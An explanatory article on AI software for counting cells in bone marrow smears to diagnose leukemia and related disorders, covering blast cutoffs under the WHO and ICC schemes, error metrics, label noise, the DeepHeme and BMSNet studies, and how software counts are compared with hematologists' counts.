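# AI-assisted leukemia diagnosis from bone marrow smears: reliability and clinical validation

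## What does a bone marrow smear show, and what does the software do with it?

Leukemia is a cancer of the blood-forming cells in the bone marrow. In healthy marrow, stem cells divide and their descendants mature in stages into red cells, platelets and white cells, which pass into the blood. In leukemia, one mutated cell multiplies into a large clone. In the acute forms, these cells stay immature and crowd out normal blood formation, which can cause anemia, infections and bleeding within weeks. Acute myeloid leukemia (AML) starts in the precursors of granulocytes, monocytes, red cells and platelets. Acute lymphoblastic leukemia (ALL) starts in the precursors of lymphocytes. Acute promyelocytic leukemia (APL) is a subtype of AML that can cause fatal bleeding within days of diagnosis. Myelodysplastic neoplasms (MDS) are related disorders in which the marrow makes misshapen cells and releases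 too few of them. Some cases progress to AML.

Doctors diagnose leukemia partly by looking at marrow cells under a microscope. Since about 2017, research groups have trained neural networks, programs that learn from labelled examples, to do some of this work. How much anyone should trust such a program to help diagnose a patient depends first on what a smear can show.

### From the needle to the slide

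A doctor numbs the skin over the back of the pelvis, pushes a hollow needle into the bone and draws liquid marrow into a syringe. This sample, called an aspirate, contains small particles of marrow tissue in blood. A technician spreads a drop along a glass slide, or crushes a particle between two slides, to separate the cells. A Wright-Giemsa or May-Grünwald-Giemsa stain then turns the nuclei purple and colors the cytoplasm and its granules. Where possible, the doctor also takes a core biopsy, a thin cylinder of solid marrow that preserves the tissue structure destroyed by smearing.

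The needle always draws some blood along with the marrow. *Myeloid and Mixed or Ambiguous Lineage Neoplasms* (2026), a draft reporting guide from the International Collaboration on Cancer Reporting (ICCR), warns that heavy dilution with blood makes the share of immature cells look too low. Software cannot correct for marrow cells that are missing from the slide.

### What the hematologist looks for

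The most important cell is the blast, the earliest stage that a microscopist can recognize. It typically has a large nucleus with finely textured chromatin and a thin rim of cytoplasm. In the granulocyte line, a myeloblast becomes a promyelocyte as it fills with granules, then a myelocyte, then a metamyelocyte with an indented nucleus, and finally a neutrophil with a segmented nucleus. Red cell precursors, or erythroblasts, shrink, condense their nuclei and expel them. These stages form a continuum, and experts often disagree about cells near the boundary between two stages.

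The hematologist also looks for dysplasia, meaning abnormal shape or development. Examples are neutrophils with too few nuclear lobes or too few granules, red cell precursors with budding or multiple nuclei, and undersized megakaryocytes (the large cells that make platelets). ICCR treats dysplasia as significant when it affects at least 10% of the cells in a lineage. Auer rods, which are thin rods of fused granules inside a blast, show that the blast is myeloid and abnormal. The World Health Organization's classification puts MDS with Auer rods in the highest-blast group even when the blast percentage is lower.

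Which cells count as blasts depends on the disease as well as the cell's shape. Monoblasts, promonocytes and megakaryoblasts count. Promyelocytes count only in acute promyelocytic leukemia (APL). *Importance of Classical Morphology in the Diagnosis of Myelodysplastic Syndrome* excludes early red cell precursors except in a rare leukemia of the red cell line. A program could therefore identify every promyelocyte correctly and still report the wrong blast percentage if it isn't given the patient's diagnosis.

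For a differential count, a hematologist or technician picks a well-spread area beside a marrow particle, identifies each nucleated cell, and reports every type as a percentage. In the *ICSH guidelines for the standardization of bone marrow specimens and reports* (2008), the International Council for Standardization in Haematology recommends counting 500 cells when the diagnosis depends on an exact percentage, and accepts 300 otherwise. Little evidence supports any particular number. *Cell Count Differentials by Cytomorphology and Next-Generation Flow Cytometry* lists eleven recommendations, ranging from 200 to 1,000 cells, and ten of them rest on expert opinion. ICCR now considers 300 adequate in most cases, while *Proposed minimal diagnostic criteria for myelodysplastic syndromes (MDS) and potential pre-MDS conditions* sets a minimum of 500 for suspected MDS.

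The measured percentage of blasts varies by chance, even when every cell is identified correctly. If blasts truly make up 20% of a marrow, about 95 in 100 counts of 500 cells will give a figure between 16.5% and 23.5%.

### The thresholds

Those few percentage points matter because diagnosis and treatment change at fixed cutoffs. After chemotherapy, complete remission requires fewer than 5% blasts in the marrow, along with recovery of the blood counts. Since 2022, hematologists have had two competing schemes for diagnosis, the 5th edition of the World Health Organization (WHO) classification and the International Consensus Classification (ICC). For an adult with a myeloid neoplasm in the MDS–AML range and no disease-defining genetic abnormality, the two schemes classify the marrow blast percentage as follows.

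| Blasts in marrow | WHO 5th edition | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | MDS with low blasts | MDS without excess blasts |
| 5–9% | MDS with increased blasts-1 | MDS with excess blasts |
| 10–19% | MDS with increased blasts-2 | MDS/AML |
| 20% or more | AML | AML |

(Healthy marrow also has under 5% blasts, so the top row presupposes other evidence of MDS. Blasts in peripheral blood have their own, lower cutoffs for MDS.)

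The WHO's editors considered lowering the AML blast cutoff to 10% but decided against it, reasoning that any cutoff on a biological continuum is arbitrary and that a lower one could lead to overtreatment. *Putting the I in AML* (De Marchi, Ciotti et al., 2026) points out that disagreement over a blast count near 10% or 20% can change both the diagnosis and the treatment.

Genetic findings override much of the table. The WHO 5th edition sets no minimum blast count for most AML types with a defining genetic abnormality, including APL with its *PML::RARA* gene fusion and AML with an *NPM1* mutation. According to ICCR, it still requires 20% blasts for AML with *BCR::ABL1*, AML with a *CEBPA* mutation, myelodysplasia-related AML, and a small group with other defined genetic alterations. The ICC requires 10% for most genetic types. According to *Comparison of the World Health Organisation and International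 Consensus Classification*, the ICC requires 20% for AML with *BCR::ABL1*, AML with mutated *TP53*, and myelodysplasia-related AML.

The WHO scheme and the ICC can give the same patient different diagnoses. A patient with an *NPM1* mutation and 8% blasts has AML under the WHO scheme and MDS under the ICC. With a qualifying *CEBPA* mutation and 12% blasts, the diagnosis is MDS under the WHO scheme and AML under the ICC. Even a perfect cell count would not resolve these disagreements, because the schemes have different blast requirements for each mutation.

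### What the other tests add

The smear's great advantage is speed. Norouziani, Yakobov and colleagues (2026) report in *Whole-slide imaging in hematopathology* that a hematologist often reviews it within four to six hours of the patient's visit. The hematologist then uses the findings to decide which other tests are urgent.

Flow cytometry tags cells with fluorescent antibodies and passes them through a laser beam. The pattern of proteins on each cell shows whether blasts belong to the myeloid, B-cell or T-cell line, and it can separate blasts from lymphocytes that look much the same on a smear. Flow cytometry is a poor substitute for the visual count, though, because some blasts lack CD34, the usual marker of immaturity, and dilution of the marrow sample with blood affects this test too. ICCR adds that flow cytometry can overstate the blast share when the laboratory divides by white cells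 instead of all nucleated cells.

Cytogenetics looks for changes in the chromosomes. A laboratory examines at least 20 dividing cells before it reports that the chromosomes are normal. It can also use fluorescent probes to test quickly for a specific rearrangement. Sequencing finds smaller changes, such as mutations in *NPM1*, *CEBPA*, *FLT3* and *TP53*, as well as gene fusions. The ICSH guidelines require the final interpretation to combine all these results with the blood, smear, core biopsy and clinical findings. Doctors can issue a provisional diagnosis while results are pending, but the final diagnosis includes information that nobody can determine with certainty from a smear.

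### Three different products

"AI for bone marrow smears" can mean three kinds of software. A cell locator finds the nucleated cells and shows them to a person, who decides what each one is. An automated counter also classifies the cells and calculates the percentage of each type. A diagnosis predictor predicts a disease or a mutation from the images, sometimes without classifying any individual cell.

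Locators and automated counts overlap in practice because commercial systems usually display the cells already sorted under proposed labels. These initial labels are called the pre-classification. During expert review, a hematologist corrects them on screen, and some papers call the result post-classification. Pozdnyakova (2025), in *Hematopathology Practice in the Digital Era*, describes the same arrangement for peripheral blood smears, where laboratories have used it for longer.

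These products fail in different ways. If a locator misses a cell, nobody looks at it. If an automated count mislabels a cell, the percentages shift, but an expert can recount from the images. A diagnosis predictor may give the expert no count to check. Researchers have built models that estimate from a smear whether a patient's AML has an *NPM1* mutation, and De Marchi and colleagues judge that these could give early hints but cannot replace molecular tests. Pozdnyakova describes a more ambitious system that would complete the straightforward cases and send the rest to a hematologist. It would need models that combine the smear with the biopsy, flow cytometry and genetics, and as of 2025 nobody had developed such models.

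### From slide to labelled cells

*Automated bone marrow cytology using deep learning to generate a histogram* (Moosavi Tayebi, Mu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system that went from the raw scan to the final cell percentages without a person choosing where to look. At that time no company sold a clinical-grade tool for marrow, though regulators have since authorized one. The system is still a useful example because its developers reported the errors of each stage separately. All the slides came from one reference center in Hamilton, Ontario, so the figures below cover new patients from the same laboratory but don't cover other hospitals.

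First, a scanner photographs the smear piece by piece and joins the pieces into one large image, in this case at 40× magnification. The smallest distance it can resolve is R = 0.61λ/NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. For green light (0.55 micrometers), a lens with an NA of 0.75 separates points 0.45 micrometers apart, and an oil-immersion lens with an NA of 1.4 separates points 0.24 micrometers apart. Seeing fine granules and Auer rods requires that kind of resolution. But a higher NA also leaves a thinner layer in focus, and because smears are uneven, cells above or below that layer are blurred. Photographing several layers helps but takes longer. Norouziani and colleagues cite a study of cervical cell samples in which three layers raised the scanning time from about 15 minutes to about 40.

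Next the software has to find readable areas, because much of a smear is too thick, too crushed or too empty to use. Moosavi Tayebi and colleagues laid a grid of 300 small tiles over each of 250 patients' slides, and an expert marked each tile as suitable or not. Only 4,750 of the 75,000 tiles were suitable. A neural network trained on these judgments reached 97% accuracy, but a program that rejected every tile would have reached 94%. Of the tiles the network accepted, 90% were suitable, and it found 78% of all the suitable tiles. The developers preferred losing good tiles to accepting bad ones, which is sensible as long as the lost tiles resemble the other suitable ones. If a network favours thin, clean areas over the crowded ones beside the marrow particles, the cell count could over-represent marrow diluted with blood.

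The third stage is detection. The system used YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a type of network that draws a box around each object and estimates its class in the same pass. The researchers counted a predicted box as a match if the area it shared with the expert's box was at least half of the total area the two covered. Crowding can cause errors because two touching cells may end up in one box, and a cell without a box is not counted.

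The network then classified each object into one of 19 classes, some of them non-cellular, such as debris and platelet clumps. Experts had labelled the first 719 tiles by hand. For the next 2,766, the network proposed labels and the experts corrected them, which was faster and let the team concentrate on rare cells. The typical mistake at this stage is confusing cells that look alike, especially blasts and lymphocytes.

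### Precision, recall and F1

Three numbers describe such mistakes. Suppose software labels 500 marrow cells, and an expert panel has already settled what each one is. (These figures are invented.)

| True type | Software: blast | Software: lymphocyte | Software: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blast | 81 | 6 | 3 | 90 |
| Lymphocyte | 15 | 42 | 3 | 60 |
| Other | 12 | 4 | 334 | 350 |
| Total | 108 | 52 | 340 | 500 |

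Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of true blasts that the software finds, here 81 of 90, or 0.90. Precision is the share of cells it labels as blasts that are true blasts, here 81 of 108, or 0.75. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.82 here. It is closer to the lower value, so labelling every cell a blast cannot produce a high F1.

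The patient's report gives the blast share, not precision, recall or F1. In this example, the true share is 90 of 500 cells, or 18%, but the software reports 108 of 500, or 21.6%. Without genetic information, that difference changes the diagnosis from MDS to AML under the WHO scheme. In general, the reported share equals the true share multiplied by recall and divided by precision. The F1 score doesn't show whether the software overcounts or undercounts blasts, because swapping precision and recall turns an overcount into an undercount but leaves F1 unchanged.

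Precision also depends on how many blasts the sample contains. Suppose the same software, which mislabels about 6.6% of non-blasts, analyzes 500 cells from a marrow in remission, 10 of which are true blasts. It finds 9 of them and adds about 32 false ones. The reported blast percentage is then 8% instead of 2%, well over the remission threshold, and precision falls to about 0.22. Precision measured on a test set full of leukemia samples is therefore a poor guide to precision on follow-up samples.

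For blasts, Moosavi Tayebi and colleagues reported a precision of 0.87, a recall of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.88. By the rule above, the software would report a true blast share of 20% as roughly 20.7% on average, although the error in a single patient could be much larger. The F1 for lymphocytes was lower, at 0.69. Promyelocytes, which count as blast equivalents in APL, the leukemia that most urgently needs treatment, had the lowest F1 of all 16 classes scored, at 0.64 (precision 0.60, recall 0.67).

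The average F1 score was 0.78. When two additional hematopathologists evaluated the system's output, they agreed with it almost perfectly, with Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.97 and 0.98. They may have agreed so closely because they were judging labels already on the screen, and accepting a plausible label is much easier than arriving at the same one independently. The F1 scores are therefore the safer guide to the system's performance.

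### From labels to a report

After labelling the cells, the software counts them by type. The Hamilton system kept a running histogram of cell types and, after about 800 cells, began checking how much each new tile changed it. It measured the change using the chi-square distance, ½ Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² ÷ (xᵢ + yᵢ), where xᵢ and yᵢ are the values for cell type i in the two histograms being compared. The system stopped counting once the distance fell below a set level. Normal marrows usually needed 100 to 200 tiles and AML marrows 400 to 500, for a total of between 1,000 and 5,000 cells in about five minutes.

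Counting more cells reduces random error but does not correct mislabelling. For a true blast share of 20%, the margin of error shrinks from about 3.5 percentage points either way with 500 cells to about 1.1 with 5,000. But if the software labels one in four lymphocytes as blasts, as in the invented table, the histogram will settle on the wrong answer. This is the main way the tally can mislead, because a stable number looks correct even when the labels are wrong.

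In the last stage, an expert reviews the pictures. Pozdnyakova describes marrow software from the company Scopio Labs that checks specimen quality, recommends regions, pre-classifies thousands of cells, displays 500 of them as a representative sample, and drafts a report for the expert to change or accept. Alwahaibi and Alwahaibi (2026), in *Advancements in bone marrow biopsy*, propose adding flags on uncertain cells and a second review for borderline cases. They also propose that suspicious patterns, such as excess blasts or atypical promyelocytes, trigger flow cytometry and genetic tests.

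The software sorts cell images into galleries, one for each cell type, and a hematologist checking the blast count would naturally open the blast gallery. Removing cells wrongly labeled as blasts raises precision, but it doesn't recover the blasts the software missed. Those are mostly in the lymphocyte gallery, and they stay uncounted unless someone reviews that gallery too. In the invented example, a hematologist who corrected only the blast gallery would lower the blast percentage from 21.6% to 16.2%, when the true figure is 18%.

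## How reliable is the hematologist's count, and how is software compared with it?

In the invented example, the true blast share was known to be 18%, but in real smears it is unknown. Researchers usually judge software against a hematologist's count, which depends on which cells the hematologist looks at, the quality of the sample and how the hematologist classifies each cell. If the software disagrees with the count, either may be wrong.

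### Which cells the hematologist counts

Suppose a fraction p of the nucleated cells in a marrow are blasts, and a hematologist picks n cells at random and classifies every one correctly. The number of blasts in the count follows the binomial distribution, and the measured share has a standard error of √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). About 95 in 100 counts fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true share. For a true share of 20% and 500 cells, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points, which gives the earlier range of 16.5% to 23.5%. With 200 cells, the standard error is 2.8 points and the range is 14.5% to 25.5%.

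If blasts make up 18% of a patient's marrow cells, just under the 20% cutoff for AML, there is about a 13% chance that a 500-cell count will show 20% or more, and about a 26% chance that a 200-cell count will.

Two hematologists who never misname a cell will still get different results if they count different cells. The standard error of the difference between their results is √2 times that of a single count, so at a true share of 20%, two perfect 500-cell counts will differ by up to 5 percentage points in 95 of 100 cases. Software that counted 5,000 cells without a mistake would still differ from a hematologist's 500-cell count by up to 3.7 points in 95 of 100 cases, because of the hematologist's own sampling error.

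*Cell Count Differentials by Cytomorphology and Next-Generation Flow Cytometry* describes a test of whether counting 200 cells is enough in practice. Hematologists examined 660 consecutive samples and recorded the cell percentages after counting 200 cells and again after 500. In 110 samples, they could not find 500 cells to count. In the other 550, the two blast percentages fell on opposite sides of a cutoff (5%, 10% or 20%) in only six patients, and the researchers concluded that 200 cells are usually enough.

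That conclusion is probably right for most patients, but the test was easy to pass. The first 200 cells were also part of the 500, so the two results shared much of their sampling error. At 20% blasts, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 percentage points for these overlapping counts and 3.3 for separate ones. Also, only 30 of the 550 samples had 5% blasts or more. The researchers advise counting at least 500 cells when the result is close to a cutoff.

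The binomial formula also assumes that blasts are mixed evenly through the smear. In one of the six patients, who had MDS, the count was 2% blasts after 200 cells and 8% after 500, so about 12% of the last 300 cells were blasts. Chance alone would almost never produce such a jump, so the hematologist had probably moved into an area where blasts were more common. When a smear is uneven, the true margin of error is wider than the formula gives, and counting more cells from the same area doesn't correct for this.

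Dilution of the marrow sample with blood can cause a larger error than chance. If a quarter of the nucleated cells on a slide came from blood without blasts, a marrow with 20% blasts would appear to have 15%. Tettero, Heidinga and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of hemodilution on flow cytometry based measurable residual disease assessment*, measured the effect in 30 AML patients in remission. They drew three successive samples of about 2 mL through the same needle and used flow cytometry to look for measurable residual disease, leukemic cells too few to see reliably under a microscope. The median share of these cells fell from 0.055% in the first sample to 0.045% in the second and 0.040% in the third, and was 0.01% in peripheral blood. The share of all blasts, including normal ones, also fell after the first sample.

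The doctors had already set aside the first milliliter for the smear, as is common, so in this hospital dilution affected the flow cytometry more than the visual count. Smears at other hospitals may be more diluted. According to *Bone marrow hemodilution assessment in multiple myeloma MRD*, dilution is lowest in the first 2 to 4 mL and gets worse with larger volumes, later draws and scarring of the marrow. In *Standardizing Clinical Workflow for Assessing Minimal Residual Disease by Flow Cytometry*, researchers judged 134 of 556 marrow samples from patients with myeloma, a cancer of plasma cells, too diluted for a sensitive test because they contained so few mast cells, which live in marrow and are nearly absent from blood.

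### What the hematologist calls each cell

In *WHO/ICC Classification for Myelodysplastic Neoplasms/Syndromes Performs Better for Subtype Cytomorphological Diagnosis?* (Vicente, Luna and colleagues, 2024), 13 hematologists from eight Spanish hospitals read the same smears from 44 patients with MDS. The readers worked independently and counted at least 500 marrow cells per patient. They knew the patients' blood counts but not their histories or genetic results.

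The intraclass correlation for the blast percentage was 0.68, which means that about two thirds of the variation in the results came from real differences between patients and the rest came from the readers and chance. For categories, the researchers used kappa, which is (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance). If readers agree on 80% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6.

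| What the 13 hematologists judged in the marrow | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Blasts under 5% | 0.62 |
| Blasts 5–9% | 0.34 |
| Blasts 10–19% | 0.58 |
| Dysplasia in at least 10% of megakaryocytes | 0.36 |
| Dysplasia in at least 10% of red cell precursors | 0.34 |
| Dysplasia in at least 10% of granulocytes and their precursors | 0.05 |

The overall kappa for blasts was 0.51. Agreement was worst between 5% and 9%, a narrow band with a cutoff at each end. Sampling error explains some of this, but if every cell were classified correctly, a 500-cell count of a marrow with 7% blasts would fall outside the band only about 4 times in 100. The readers were therefore probably also classifying cells differently. Agreement was better in the 10–19% band, perhaps because no patient in the study had AML and the readers had little occasion to disagree about the 20% cutoff. The study therefore left this cutoff,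 the most important one for diagnosing leukemia, largely untested.

A kappa of 0.05 for granulocyte dysplasia is barely better than chance. It may understate how well the readers agreed, because kappa drops sharply when nearly all patients belong in the same category, and all of these patients had MDS. When the readers gave a percentage of abnormal cells instead of a yes or no, the intraclass correlation was 0.45, which is still poor for a feature that helps define the disease.

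Some experts report much better agreement. In *Cytomorphology review of 100 newly diagnosed lower-risk MDS patients* (de Swart, Smith and colleagues, 2017), 11 specialists met for three days and independently read slides from 98 patients in a European registry. The intraclass correlation was 0.85 for whether the patient had MDS and 0.83 for the subtype. For dysplasia, the correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.72. At least one reader chose a different blast category on only 6% of the slides.

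These figures are not directly comparable with the Spanish ones, for two reasons. First, the panel scored 88% of its slides as having under 5% blasts, the range in which the Spanish readers also agreed best. Second, the panel's coefficient was an average one. If it is the usual average-measures form, it measures the reliability of the panel's mean result, which is higher than a single reader's. With eight readers per case, a panel value of 0.85 corresponds to about 0.41 for a single reader, and one or two people normally produce a patient's report.

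In the Düsseldorf data, local doctors had placed 14 of the patients in the group with 5–9% blasts. The specialists reviewed these patients 106 times in total, choosing the same group in 21 reviews and a category with under 5% blasts in 63. They agreed well with one another but poorly with the local doctors in this range, where the Spanish readers also had trouble.

Counting myeloblasts is easier than recognizing dysplasia, and *Image-based explainable artificial intelligence accurately identifies myelodysplastic neoplasms* calls it "rather straightforward" by comparison. But with a kappa of about 0.5, which De Marchi and colleagues also give as typical for manual blast counts, two competent people could easily give the same patient different diagnoses.

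### When experts write both the training labels and the answer key

Developers train most cell-classifying software on labels assigned by hematologists, then test it against more labels from the same hematologists. In *A Hematologist-Level Deep Learning Algorithm (BMSNet)* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2020), three hematologists at a hospital in Taipei each sorted 17,319 marrow cells into eight categories, including "unable to identify". The majority vote became the label. For 1,109 cells (6.4%), all three gave different answers, and the researchers put these cells under "unable to identify". Agreement between pairs of hematologists was decent, with kappas of 0.73 to 0.79, but the categories were very coarse. The team had started with more than 20 and merged them because even trained specialists could not reliably separate neighboring stages of maturation.

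Hematologists disagreed most about monocytes. One identified 89% of the cells that the majority called monocytes, but the majority agreed with only 26% of this hematologist's monocyte labels. A colleague identified 38%, and the majority agreed with 66% of the colleague's monocyte labels. A network trained on the first hematologist's labels would have labeled many other cells as monocytes, while one trained on the second's would have missed most monocytes.

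Researchers call such errors and inconsistencies label noise. A network can average out random noise if it sees enough examples, but not a shared habit, such as a department's tendency to call small blasts lymphocytes, which it learns as if it were a rule. Testing on labels from the same department won't reveal the problem. If a panel mislabels 5% of the test cells, a flawless program would score 95%, while one that had learned some of the panel's mistakes could score 97%.

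Consensus labels are better than one person's. If three readers are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 97% of the time. Readers who trained in the same place probably make some of the same mistakes, which makes the gain smaller. But consensus labels make it easy for software to outscore an expert, because the software was trained on thousands of majority votes, while the expert relies on one person's judgment and perhaps another hospital's conventions. A higher score shows only that the software agrees with the panel more often than the expert does. If the software correctly identified a cell that the panel had mislabeled, that would count as an error.

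Wu and colleagues found signs of this effect. When six hematologists and the software analyzed the same ten smears, the software's results were closest to those of the three hematologists who had trained it. Its agreement with the other three was lower but still within the range of agreement among the hematologists. The same caution applies to De Marchi and colleagues' report that a model called CytoDiffusion classified peripheral blood cells more accurately than trained hematologists.

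### DeepHeme

*DeepHeme, a high-performance, generalizable deep ensemble for bone marrow morphometry* (2025) contains the best-known recent claim of expert-level performance on marrow cells. DeepHeme identifies a cell's type from a picture of that single cell. It is a "snapshot ensemble", meaning the developers saved several versions of a network during one training run and combined their predictions.

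The developers trained the software on 30,394 cell images from 40 patients at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), all with normal-looking marrow. They tested it first on 8,507 images from 10 other UCSF patients, then on two sets from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, which used a different scanner. One set had 2,694 images from 10 patients with normal marrow, and the other had 11,076 images from 655 patients with normal or diseased marrow. When the developers compared the software's cell labels with those of three experts from different academic hospitals, its accuracy was comparable or better.

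An earlier account from the same group, *Deep Learning for Morphology-Based, Bone Marrow Cell Classification* (Sun, Cleave and colleagues, 2023), describes 23 cell classes with labels agreed among hematopathologists. The average F1 score was 0.89 at UCSF and 0.85 at the second hospital. Sun and colleagues call this a decrease of only 4%. That is a good result for a new hospital with a new scanner, but the shortfall from a perfect score grew by about a third, from 0.11 to 0.15. The average also gives blasts no more weight than any other class.

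For leukemia, the most important question about this comparison is whether it included leukemic blasts. The 2025 abstract mentions diseased marrow only in the second hospital's larger set and does not specify which images the three experts labelled. If they labelled the UCSF test set, they saw no leukemic blasts, because all 10 patients had normal marrow. Normal marrow contains a few blasts, but leukemic ones can differ in size, nuclear shape and granules, and they vary between patients. *Interpretable multiple instance learning for hematologic diagnosis from peripheral blood smears* (Singi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by members of the same group, describes DeepHeme's 23 classes as those found in normal marrow and acknowledges that cell classifiers can mislabel abnormal variants. Until someone publishes a comparison on leukemic cells, it is safest to read the result as showing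 that the software matched experts on mostly normal cells.

Matching the experts on single-cell pictures is still an achievement, because telling a promyelocyte from a myelocyte is hard and earlier models often failed outside the laboratory that built them. But a hematologist does much more than classify single cells. Someone or something has to choose the area of the smear and find the cells before DeepHeme can classify them. Sun and colleagues built programs for those steps, but they compared DeepHeme with the experts on single cells with agreed labels. The format may also have put the experts at a disadvantage, because at a microscope they can refocus and compare a doubtful cell with its neighbors.

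The larger New York set also could not show whether DeepHeme reports the right blast percentage for a patient, because it averages about 17 images per patient and a differential count needs hundreds.

Memorial Sloan Kettering's announcement, *Introducing DeepHeme, A New AI Tool To Improve Blood Cancer Diagnosis*, states the claim more broadly, saying that the model matches or exceeds expert pathologists and cuts a task of more than 30 minutes to seconds. It gives the number of training images as nearly 50,000, which is closer to the combined training and test sets (52,671) than to the 30,394 training images in the paper. The hospital was more careful about clinical use, which it planned to start only after further validation.

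### Flow cytometry and the final diagnosis as answer keys

To show that software is more accurate than hematologists, researchers need a reference count that doesn't come from hematologists looking at the same cells. Flow cytometry is the obvious candidate because it measures tens of thousands of cells, which nearly removes sampling error, and doesn't depend on how the cells look under a microscope.

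Wu and colleagues used it to evaluate BMSNet in 70 patients with acute leukemia or MDS, some before treatment and some after. They reported the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a method gives a higher blast percentage to a randomly chosen patient above the threshold than to a randomly chosen patient below it. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

| Patients and threshold (flow cytometry) | BMSNet | Hematologists | Pathologists |
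|---|---|---|---|
| All, more than 5% blasts | 0.948 | 0.929 | 0.985 |
| All, more than 20% blasts | 0.942 | 0.981 | 0.980 |
| MDS only, more than 5% blasts | 0.888 | 0.765 | 0.954 |

The software did slightly better than the hematologists at 5% and worse at 20%. The pathologists did best at 5%, but they had also used antibody stains to identify cells. Only 21 patients had MDS, so the gap between 0.888 and 0.765 could easily shrink in a larger group. Technicians chose and focused the 20 photographs per smear that the software analyzed.

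AUC is also limited because it depends only on how the program ranks patients. A program that doubled every blast percentage would keep the same AUC but diagnose AML in people with 11% blasts.

Flow cytometry can miss blasts that lack CD34, but its biggest other problem is that it can undercount the total number of nucleated cells. Laboratories usually dissolve the red cells before the measurement, which also destroys many of their nucleated precursors. Suppose 500 nucleated marrow cells include 75 blasts and 200 red cell precursors. A smear count gives 75 of 500, or 15%. If all the precursors are lost, flow cytometry gives 75 of 300, or 25%. A program that agreed with flow cytometry in this patient would give the wrong blast percentage for a diagnosis based on all nucleated cells.

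The two tests also often use different portions of the sample. *Technical Aspects of Flow Cytometry-based Measurable Residual Disease Quantification*, based on the experience of a European expert group, recommends taking less than 5 mL from the first draw. If the smear used up that draw, the flow result may come from more diluted marrow. Flow cytometry also depends on human judgment, because an operator usually decides where one cell population ends and the next begins. De Marchi and colleagues note that results vary between operators, instruments and centers.

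Software can also be compared with the final diagnosis, which draws on genetics, flow cytometry, the core biopsy and the patient's history. This diagnosis matters most to the patient, and it can reveal errors that a whole panel of microscopists would share. Singi and colleagues used it for a model that reads peripheral blood smears, labelling each smear with the diagnosis from the patient's marrow report. The model could therefore be scored as correct for recognizing AML even when the blood contained hardly any blasts.

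The final diagnosis is a coarse test of a cell counter, though. A program could report 35% blasts instead of 60% and still be correct about AML. Genetic findings can also settle the diagnosis whatever the count, and the WHO and ICC classifications sometimes differ. The diagnosis also isn't a fully independent reference, because it is partly based on the hematologist's blast count. If that count was 21% and the true share was 18%, the recorded diagnosis is AML, and software that reports 18% is marked wrong.

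No single reference standard avoids all of these problems. A sensible study of an automated counter would have several hematologists count each smear independently and combine their results into a reference blast percentage. It would then use flow cytometry and genetics to investigate the patients for whom the software disagrees with that reference. It would do the same for a random sample of the patients for whom they agree, to catch errors that the software and the hematologists share.

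### Comparing two sets of counts

Software can be tested at the level of cells, slides or patients. A cell-level test shows whether it identifies individual cells correctly. A slide-level test shows whether it reports the right percentages from a whole smear when it also has to choose the area to count. It also shows whether a second scan, or a second slide from the same patient, gives the same result. A patient-level test shows whether those percentages lead to the right diagnosis or the right decision about remission.

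Large numbers of cells can make a study look more precise than it is, because cells from one patient share a stain, a smear and often a disease. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cells per patient and ρ is the correlation between results for cells from the same patient. DeepHeme's first test set had about 851 images per patient. With an assumed ρ of just 0.05, the design effect would be 43.5, and the 8,507 images would carry about as much information as 196 independent ones. For the same reason, developers must put all of a patient's cells in either the training set or the test set, as Wu and colleagues did.

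At slide level, many papers report the correlation between the software's percentages and the hematologist's. A high correlation is easy to get and can hide a serious error, as these invented results for six patients show.

| Patient | Hematologist: blasts | Software: blasts | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 4% | +2 |
| B | 4% | 8% | +4 |
| C | 8% | 11% | +3 |
| D | 17% | 21% | +4 |
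| E | 30% | 32% | +2 |
| F | 55% | 58% | +3 |

The correlation is 0.999, but the software's percentage is too high for all six patients, which puts three of them over a cutoff (B over 5%, C over 10% and D over 20%). Correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, whether or not the two methods agree along that line. It also rises when the sample includes patients with very high and very low percentages.

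A correlation across several cell types within one smear can also be high when the individual percentages are wrong. In the ten-smear contest, Wu and colleagues correlated each reader's percentages for four cell types with those from flow cytometry. The average correlation was 0.960 for the software and between 0.952 and 0.990 for the six hematologists. Suppose flow cytometry gives 60% blasts, 20% myeloid cells, 15% lymphoid cells and 5% monocytes, and a reader reports 50%, 25%, 15% and 10%. The correlation is 0.99 even though the blast percentage is off by 10 points.

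The Bland-Altman method looks at the differences directly. The researcher plots each patient's difference between the two methods against the average of the two, and then calculates the mean difference, or bias, and the standard deviation of the differences. The 95% limits of agreement are the bias ± 1.96 standard deviations. In the example, the bias is 3 points and the standard deviation is 0.9, so the limits run from 1.2 to 4.8 points. About 95 in 100 future patients should have a difference in that range, if the differences follow a bell curve and don't depend on the blast percentage. (Six patients are far too few to estimate the limits well.)

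In real counts, the differences depend on the blast percentage. Sampling alone gives two perfect 500-cell counts limits of agreement of about ±5 points at 20% blasts and ±2.7 points at 5%. Limits calculated over all patients may therefore be too wide for remission samples and too narrow for new leukemias, so a good paper reports them separately by range. *Cell Count Differentials by Cytomorphology and Next-Generation Flow Cytometry* used bias plots and Deming regression, which fits a line while allowing for error in both methods. An intercept other than 0 suggests a constant bias, and a slope other than 1 suggests a bias that grows with the blast percentage.

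The comparison also depends on whether the software and the hematologist counted the same cells. If both label the same 500 images, sampling error doesn't affect the result, and the comparison tests only the labels. The limits of agreement will be wider if each chooses its own cells, but closer to what a laboratory would see in practice. Either way, the fair benchmark is how closely a second hematologist agrees with the first on the same slides. Limits of ±6 points would look poor if the two hematologists stayed within ±4, but acceptable if they differed by ±8.

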